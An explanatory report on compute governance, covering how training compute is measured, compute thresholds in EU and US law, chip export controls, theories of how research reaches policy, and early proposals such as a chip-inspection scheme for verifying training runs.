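# How proposals to govern AI through computing power became law, and how research influences AI policy

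## Computing power and why a law can refer to it

Compute governance means that governments observe or control the development of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", it uses. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. From about 2018, researchers argued that governments could restrict the sale of those chips, track where they go, or attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. Versions of these ideas are now in European Union law, the laws of several American states, and American export rules. Another took effect through a US presidential order and lasted less than fifteen months. It is harder to tell whether the research caused any of this, because governments had their own reasons to act.

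### Chips, data centres and models

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they suit AI because they do many multiplications and additions at once, far more than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Some companies also design chips only for AI.

One chip is much too slow to train a large model, so developers wire thousands of them together in a data centre. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, by Meta's Llama Team (2024), describes one such site in unusual detail. Each server held eight H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, and two servers filled a rack. A pod of 192 racks held 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building made a cluster of about 24,000. The largest Llama 3 model trained on up to 16,384 of them. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so those chips alone could draw more than 11 megawatts.

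A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and works back through the network, adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding.

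Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its parameters. For a model of Llama 3's size, a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 8 × 10^14 arithmetic steps, so the model would have to produce about 47 billion such answers to use as much computation as its training run did. Popular services do reach such volumes, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that inference can in time exceed training by several orders of magnitude. A threshold on training compute excludes all computation used for inference.

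### Counting the arithmetic

Most of these laws use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, as their unit. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast a chip or cluster works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s). At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

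The American executive order of October 2023 used both units, so confusing them means misreading the law. It based one reporting duty on the total operations used to train a model and another on the speed of a computing cluster, regardless of how the owner used it.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives the total:

C = 6 × N × D

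Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of six.

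Two models released by Meta show the formula at work:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second result matches Meta's published figure. It puts the larger model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the American order's 10^26, while the smaller model falls below both. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.14 × 10^23, about 1/120 of the figure for the larger Llama model.

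The formula needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, as it does in *UberWeb*'s (2026) estimates for published models. The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues judged that work small if the network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it) is well above one twelfth of the context length. For the 405-billion-parameter model, with its initial context of about 8,000 tokens, their fuller formula raises the estimate by around 4 per cent.

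This research reached official guidance almost word for word, and the path from paper to official text is rarely so easy to see. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) offers providers the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, with P for parameters, and cites Kaplan and colleagues in a footnote. The footnote contains a small error. It applies the one-twelfth test to the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically any language model would pass that version of the test. The error is unlikely to cause problems for any provider.

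The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a model used 370,000 hours of H100 chip time, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at a top speed of 989 TFLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was above the 10^25 threshold.

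A developer can therefore work out the figure before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it afterwards from its own records. This is a large part of why researchers thought a law could refer to compute.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

At the pace Meta achieved, about 400 TFLOP/s per chip, one H100 would need some 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 177 days.

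The price depends on assumptions that people often leave unstated. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed all of his assumptions and used prices from March 2024. He assumed H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and also priced a run on older A100s. The table adds a case that combines Clark's hourly price with the speed Meta reported for 16-bit arithmetic.

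| Chip and arithmetic | Top speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Rent | Days on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2,000 | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million | 88 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | about 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | 177 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 60% | $0.80 | 148 million | $119 million | 377 |

Clark then added 50 percent for bugs and cluster failures, which raised the 8-bit estimate to $104 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that, about $10 million. These figures include only chip rental for one run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. Nvidia has since sold faster chips, which can perform the same number of operations with fewer machines or in less time.

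The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. As the two H100 rows show, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach the same threshold for about half the rental cost, so a compute threshold corresponds only loosely to a level of spending.

### Why more compute has tended to bring more capability

A larger model can capture more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn, but both require more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as parameters, data and compute grow together, a relationship known as a scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) then estimated how best to divide a given compute budget between parameters and data. Scaling laws are observed regularities, not laws of nature, but developers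 stake large sums on them. Before training its largest model, Meta fitted such curves to runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to a budget nearly four thousand times larger. The curves gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. Meta used the same method to forecast the model's score on a test of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Prediction error is a less reliable guide to useful or dangerous abilities. GPT-3's developers saw almost no skill at arithmetic in their smaller models and then a jump at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Better algorithms also let later developers reach a given ability with less compute, which makes any fixed amount of compute a weaker measure of ability.

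### Four instruments

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler summarise it, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

*Reporting duties* require companies to disclose information and may require nothing more. The American order of 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests and the steps taken to protect the models from theft. Reporting duties usually rely on a threshold to determine who must report.

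*Export controls* apply to the hardware. A seller needs a government licence to send listed chips to listed destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules, which define the chips largely by their speed, regardless of what a buyer later trains on them.

*Tracking* applies to chips after they are sold. Location verification would let regulators check where exported chips have ended up. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses the methods. Customers can also rent chips, so related proposals would require cloud companies to identify the people who rent from them.

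### Legal forms, and how easily each is undone

A statute is the hardest of these rules to remove, because the legislature has to pass another statute to repeal it, unless a court strikes it down. Europe's AI Act is similarly hard to remove, since repeal would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments, but the Commission can change the Act's threshold by a simpler procedure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three American states with statutes on the most advanced models: California, New York and Illinois.

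A president can issue or revoke an executive order with only a signature. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025.

Agency rules come in between. A legislature gives an agency such as BIS the power to make rules, and that power also lets the agency withdraw them. American agencies usually have to publish a proposal and invite comments first, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of that procedure. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen its chip rules quickly, and can announce that it will not enforce a rule while it prepares to repeal it.

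Guidelines are the least binding, and the Commission may withdraw or amend its guidelines on general-purpose models whenever it finds reason to. They still matter in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

Many rules combine these forms. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write chip tracking into statute and leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The committee text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows on-site audits as well as technical checks and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. If the bill passes, only Congress could remove the duty, but officials would decide how strict it is.

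Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors look for a legislative vehicle, a bill almost certain to become law, and try to attach their own to it. They usually choose the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the NDAA. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) identifies them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the NDAA's full text was released on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week.

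### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- **May 2018:** OpenAI publishes an analysis of the growth in training compute.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip controls; President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 2024:** BIS proposes customer identification for cloud compute.
- **February 2024:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
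- **June 2024:** The European Parliament and Council adopt the AI Act.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule; President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule; members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act.
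- **18 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- **March 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes its version of the Chip Security Act.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begins.
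- **By October 2026:** Illinois enacts its law on frontier models.
- **3 December 2026:** The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approves attaching three chip bills to the NDAA.
- **8 December 2026:** A senior House Republican releases the text of the NDAA with the chip measures included.

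## How research reaches law, and how to tell that it did

OpenAI published its analysis of training compute in 2018, and about six years later the European Union adopted a law with a compute threshold in it. This sequence is not enough to conclude that the research led to the law, because governments also take ideas from companies, other governments and their own officials, and they sometimes look for research only after they have decided. Political scientists have studied how research influences policy since the 1970s, mostly in fields such as health and the environment. Their accounts lead to different expectations about compute.

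All of them try to explain adoption, which is a demanding standard because many ideas are considered but never adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as adopted when a government chooses it over alternatives and formally makes it policy.

### When an idea gets its chance

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of personnel. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and it may close within months. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon meant the model for problems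 that people can think about in more than one way. AI fits because one official may see it as a security threat and another as an industry to promote.

Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which life began. He described how specialists float ideas, draft proposals, amend them after criticism and float them again, a process he called "softening up" (passage reproduced by the University of Utah). Most policy windows, or opportunities to change policy, close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before politicians want one.

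If Kingdon's account holds for compute, the proposals should be older than the laws, and the timing of each law should depend on outside events, such as a product launch or a change of president. Researchers would then have had much influence over what the laws contain but little over whether any passed. The account's weakness is that, in hindsight, it is easy to find an open window behind almost any law that passed.

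### What officials do with research

Most researchers hope for direct use, in which an official reads a report and acts on its findings. The American sociologist Carol Weiss thought this happened less often than they supposed. In 1977 she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", and she called the slow effect on their thinking "enlightenment". Carrie Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research with policy, thinks enlightenment is probably far more common than direct use, though harder to see.

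*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven senses in which people "use" research. In one, people who have already taken a position use studies that support it as ammunition. Officials can also cite ongoing research as a reason not to act yet.

The references in policy documents often appear to have been chosen to support the policy. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes two Australian examples. In the state of Victoria's policy documents on compensation for transport injuries, every reference supported the policy, and few were to research. In documents on preventing childhood obesity, about 47 per cent of the references were to obesity research, and these were used to support the documents' claims. Neither result establishes how officials reached their decisions, because a document written to justify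 a policy will cite support for it even if its writers had no view when they began reading the evidence.

When policymakers use compute research directly, a number or formula should move from a paper into a rule, as 6 × N × D moved from Kaplan and colleagues into the European Commission's guidelines. When they use research as ammunition, they make the decision before looking for evidence, so dated drafts can reveal it. Enlightenment is the hardest to trace, because an official might come to see compute as an obvious thing to regulate without being able to name a paper that suggested it.

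### Who carries the idea

Ideas also need people to carry them into government. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on experts and international policy defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. In compute governance, such a community would consist of people who think advanced AI may be dangerous, believe that more compute brings more capability, accept scaling laws as evidence, and want governments to act on these beliefs.

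In Haas's account, such groups gain influence when officials face technical uncertainty and do not know what their own interests are. The officials ask for advice, and the advice reflects the experts' view of the world. If members of the group then get posts in ministries or international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original uncertainty. Drawing on John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, Haas also concluded that experts can shape the form of a policy, but the distribution of power still largely determines whether states follow the experts' preferences. A claim that research supplied the unit and number in a compute rule therefore needs less evidence than a claim that there would have been no rule without the research.

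Haas and his co-authors tested for influence by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The second comparison is harder to apply to compute governance, because officials anywhere could read the papers online.

Citation data offer a rough check on whether AI has an epistemic community. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations to their authors. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62 per cent of those cited, accounted for 30 per cent of the cited literature, and the leading authors formed one tight network of collaborators. In data science and AI, 3.5 per cent of the cited authors accounted for the same share, and the 300 most influential had no clear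 core. This is evidence against an epistemic community for AI as a whole, but weaker evidence against one for compute governance, a small specialism that could be close-knit inside a scattered field.

An author's prominence seems to make policy documents more likely to cite a paper, whatever its subject. Asatani and colleagues paired 2,450 climate papers by influential scientists with papers on nearly identical topics by others. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap, but they did not match the papers on quality, so some of the gap may come from better work.

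Paul Sabatier expected more conflict than Haas did. His *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) follows policy over a decade or more and looks at rival coalitions of officials, researchers, lobbyists and others. Hudson's *Advocacy Coalition Framework* quotes a later definition that requires coalition members to share core beliefs about the policy area and coordinate to a non-trivial degree. Sabatier and Weible's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* says the framework is for disputes in which people disagree about both goals and technical facts. Under the framework, people give up their positions on technical details much more readily than their core beliefs. Research might therefore persuade an opponent of AI regulation to prefer one threshold to another, but it would seldom persuade them to want regulation.

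American data support the idea that rival camps read different research. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined 424,199 references in congressional committee documents and the publications of 121 think tanks. Both sides cited 6.7 per cent of the papers that had at least two such citations, compared with the 14.1 per cent expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the overlap was only 20 to 25 per cent of that expected by chance. The measure is imprecise because it assigns each committee to the majority party, even when a witness invited by the minority introduced the paper.

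An earlier paper from the same project, *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), comes closer to showing causation. It compares committees before and after a change of control. After a switch from Republicans to Democrats, a committee made on average 188 more citations to science in the next congressional term, though the available research had hardly changed in the meantime.

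### Copying between governments

Political scientists who study policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one jurisdiction to another, usually distinguish four mechanisms. A government may learn from another's results, compete with it for business, imitate it because it is large or respected, or adopt a rule under outside pressure. Learning takes time because the first law has to produce results. If a second government copies a compute threshold before the first has enforced it, imitation or competition is a more likely explanation than learning.

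Governments read one another's documents. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, collected more than 1.2 million government documents that contain at least one reference. About 52 per cent cite only policy sources, those from governments, international organisations and think tanks. Another 24 per cent cite only scholarly work, and the rest cite both. Government agencies wrote 80 per cent of the policy sources. African governments took 13.2 per cent of their policy references from their own countries, compared with 73 per cent for a group of mostly Western European states.

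When legislatures copy each other, it is harder to count how often a paper influenced law. If one legislature takes a threshold from a paper and three others take it from that legislature, four laws contain the threshold, but only one is direct evidence that the paper had influence.

### The routes, and the traces they leave

These accounts point to a fairly small number of ways a proposal can get from a paper into a legal text. Each leaves a different kind of record, and anyone claiming influence has to address how that record could have arisen without it.

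| Route | How the idea travels | Usual record | What else could explain the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A researcher addresses a legislative committee | Dated transcript | Members invited someone who already agreed with them |
| Commissioned drafting | A legislator asks an outside group to write bill text | Successive drafts, sponsor's statements | The legislator had chosen the policy beforehand |
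| Staff moves | A researcher takes a government job | Employment dates, internal memos | The new official worked on something else |
| Fellowships | A funder pays for a specialist to work in a government office | Lists of placements | The office was already working on the idea |
| Consultation responses | A researcher comments on a proposed rule | Changes between proposal and final rule | Companies asked for the same change |
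| Expert panels | A government appoints advisers, who write a report | Report, minutes, membership | The government picked advisers to suit its plans |
| Copying from another law | Drafters take wording from another jurisdiction | Matching definitions | Both laws used a common older source |
| Industry adoption first | Companies adopt a practice and a law makes it compulsory | Dated company policies | Companies devised the practice themselves |

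One person can take several of these routes. Furnas and colleagues write that American think tanks develop policy options for politicians, and that their staff move between government, parties and campaigns. Of the 258 influential climate modellers in Asatani and colleagues' data, 97 had also written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel may have made their work prominent, or it may have recruited people whose work was already prominent.

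### Testing a claim of influence

Nobody can test whether the 2023 American order would still have contained a reporting threshold if the compute papers had not existed. Process tracing is a method for studying single cases like this. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each should have left, and looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) uses a Sherlock Holmes story as a running example.

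Collier distinguishes four tests of evidence by whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table applies them to the claim that a law took its threshold from a particular paper.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The paper's author met the drafters |
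| Hoop | Still in contention | Eliminated | The paper's proposal existed before the drafters chose the number |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A drafter's email attaches the paper and recommends its number |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete drafting record traces the number to the paper alone |

Real evidence is rarely so clean. Mahoney notes that when there is considerable doubt about the evidence, hoop and smoking-gun tests turn into straws in the wind. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, an organisation that publishes guidance on evaluation methods. Collier's own 2019 addendum recommends treating the strength of a test as a matter of degree, with the help of Bayes' rule:

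odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the rival is true)

Suppose a paper proposes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a later law uses the same figure. If the drafters copied it, a match was certain. If they worked alone and were equally likely to pick any of five powers of ten, the chance of a match was one in five. The match is therefore five times as likely if they copied, which turns even odds of copying into five to one, or about 83 per cent. But the drafters and the researchers may both have wanted the first round number above the compute used to train the largest existing model. They would then have reached the same figure separately, and the match would be no evidence of copying. A shared round number is therefore weak evidence. An unusual definition that runs to several lines is much stronger, and a copied mistake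 is stronger still.

Showing that research influenced a law requires evidence of three things. First, the idea must have existed before the drafters settled their text. Publication dates usually show this, but researchers also circulate drafts privately, so a paper that appeared a month after a rule might still have shaped it. Second, the drafters must have had access to the idea, through a meeting, a colleague or a document on file. Third, the texts must match in a way that chance or a shared problem would not produce.

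The last requirement, excluding rival sources, is the hardest to meet. Companies may have proposed the same rule in private. Lawmakers may also have adapted an earlier law. American officials, for example, were restricting exports of fast computers decades before anyone wrote about compute governance. Collier's addendum warns that more than one rival explanation can be true. A company might lobby for a threshold because its own staff had read the research, and it would then be more useful to ask what the lobbying and the research each contributed.

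### What citation counts miss

Counting references takes less work than process tracing, and large databases now make it possible across millions of documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed about 17.5 million documents in Overton, the largest index of policy documents. Only 7.7 per cent cited any scholarly work. The share was 31.0 per cent for think tanks, 20.9 per cent for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7 per cent for governments. Documents on legal topics cited the least research.

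Counts that start from research papers give similar results. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) matched more than 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019 with Overton and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 per cent of them. *Sci2Pol* (2025) breaks the rate down by field, with 12.34 per cent for the social sciences and humanities and 0.93 per cent for mathematics and computer science. Citations also take years to accumulate, and the rate was 6.47 per cent for papers from 2010 but only 0.78 per cent for papers from 2019. A count made soon after a compute proposal appeared would therefore find few citations, even if a government had acted on the proposal at once.

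The percentages depend heavily on which documents are counted. Furnas and colleagues studied only documents from congressional committees and ideological think tanks, and found that the share citing science rose from 5 per cent in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2020. Overton's government documents include many in which nobody would expect citations.

Fewer studies look at AI policy. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the number of AI policy documents rose sharply from 2018, and that the research they cite comes mainly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced over 1.6 million links between research articles and nearly 10,000 AI policy documents. Much of the influence it found was indirect, mainly through intergovernmental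 organisations that cited research and were then cited by governments.

Indirect citation links to policy documents cannot show which papers were influential, because nearly every paper has them. Asatani and colleagues found that chains of citations connected 93.3 per cent of papers to some policy document, while intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015.

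These methods are especially likely to miss compute research. Overton finds scholarly references by looking up each paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, in the Crossref registry. Many AI papers circulate as preprints that are not in that registry. Overton also classes think-tank reports as policy documents, so a government citation of CSET's work on chip tracking does not count as a scholarly reference. Officials may also consult a paper without mentioning it. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) notes that the people who write policy documents are often not researchers and may not follow academic citation practices.

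Statutes almost never give sources for the duties, definitions and penalties they set out. The European Union's AI Act, for example, states its compute threshold without citing any paper. Anyone trying to find where the number came from has to use drafts, impact assessments, meeting records and the recollections of the people involved.

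## The research proposals, 2018 to 2024

The two starting points for compute governance appeared in the spring of 2018, more than four years before the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China and more than five years before President Biden's order set a reporting threshold. Neither contained a rule that a government could have enacted. Over the next five years, researchers turned a way of measuring AI progress into proposals for monitoring it, and eventually suggested a numerical threshold.

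### Two papers from 2018

In March 2018, most writing on AI policy treated better hardware as one cause of AI's progress and then discussed what the technology might do. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) cited a 2016 White House report that mentioned more powerful computers only in passing. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, argued that hardware offered governments a point of control because chip production is more centralised, easier to monitor and harder to hide than software and data, which spread easily.

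Hwang expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, along with support for domestic chip industries and standards for chip design. The paper does not say which chips a government should control or who should be barred from buying them. It warns that this point of control might not last, because new methods could let machines learn from fewer examples and so need less compute. Worries about access to chips could push researchers to find such methods.

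Two months later, on 16 May, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, it would have grown sevenfold.

OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it considered that number most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Compute thresholds in law use the same quantity. OpenAI estimated it in two ways. Where a paper gave enough detail, it counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it worked from the hardware, usually assuming 33 per cent utilisation. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the two methods gave about 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations (FLOP).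 OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

The European Commission's guidelines use the same two methods, and OpenAI also ignored numerical precision when counting. These similarities are weak evidence of copying, because most engineers estimating the compute used in a training run would probably choose one of these methods.

OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms, but did not suggest regulating it. It urged people to start work on safety and malicious use, and in a later addendum to the post, it asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic research. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cautioned against reading the trend as evidence that dramatically more capable systems would arrive soon, and cited an argument that the growth would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

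### From estimates to monitoring

The next step was to use such figures to check on developers. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wanted AI companies to make claims that outsiders could test. The report had 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks, and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Three of its ten recommendations concerned hardware:

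- Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips.
- At least one AI laboratory should account in great detail for the compute used in a single project, and report whether others could do the same.
- Government funders should pay for more computing power for academics, so that they could check companies' claims.

Only the third was a request to governments, and it was for money. The argument for the second, however, already contains the basic idea of compute oversight. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has, and how much it reported using on a project, can notice a gap and ask what the rest was used for.

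Brundage and colleagues also saw that the figures might mislead, because developers mix arithmetic of different precisions, combine different kinds of chip and build on previously trained models, and there was no standard way to report any of this. They briefly mentioned that cloud companies could extend their existing customer checks to cover misuse of AI, an idea that later papers developed.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should do the measuring. They wanted officials to track research, test deployed systems and monitor who controlled the talent, data and computing resources behind AI, partly to learn whom they would need to regulate. They predicted that without this monitoring, governments would be caught by surprise and make hurried, uninformed laws.

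To measure compute, they suggested that officials estimate the operations used from published papers, as OpenAI had done. They said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. A government that followed this advice would have known only what developers chose to publish.

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and four colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which found that training compute was doubling about every six months, more slowly than OpenAI's estimate of every 3.4 months. Members of the group founded Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of models with estimates of their training compute. Anyone who wanted to propose a threshold could use the database to look up which existing models it would cover.

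### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

All these estimates relied on developers telling the truth. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could catch one that lied. The paper came out of Harvard in March 2023, and its title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had trained the year before. The paper's approach is based on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how countries use them. Similarly, the same AI chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

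The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model held in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy, and saves it where the owner cannot change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. At first, the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
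3. The inspector picks chips at random from a registry and visits them or has them sent to a neutral site. There the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the saved hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The owner must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. On a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, software reruns short stretches of the training and checks that the results nearly match. It then reports whether the run obeyed the rules, and the inspector never sees the data.

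The rules could concern total compute, the type of training data or the finished model's scores on tests.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a randomly chosen chip has a chance *q* of holding evidence of a forbidden run, the number of inspections needed for a chance *p* of finding at least one such chip is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Take a company with 100,000 H100 chips and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP spread over a year. The run would occupy 314 chips, or 0.31 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 314 will have saved at least one in any given month, so *q* is about 0.30 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection then takes 771 inspections a year. Shavit's other results for the same company show that larger runs are much easier to catch:

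| Size of run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

The calculation applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide enforcement would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The 10^25 figure describes what inspectors could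 plausibly detect, not a proposed legal threshold.

The scheme depends on the registry of chip owners, because random sampling cannot find a chip missing from it. Shavit proposed that a group of governments keep this registry, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Governments would count the chips leaving each factory, follow them through packaging and record each buyer against the chip's permanent identification number. Owners would then report resales and damage. The plan assumes that no country could build an advanced factory in secret, which seems reasonable given how few companies make the necessary machines. The hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold were a harder problem, because many lacked the security features the scheme needs and governments might not be able to find them.

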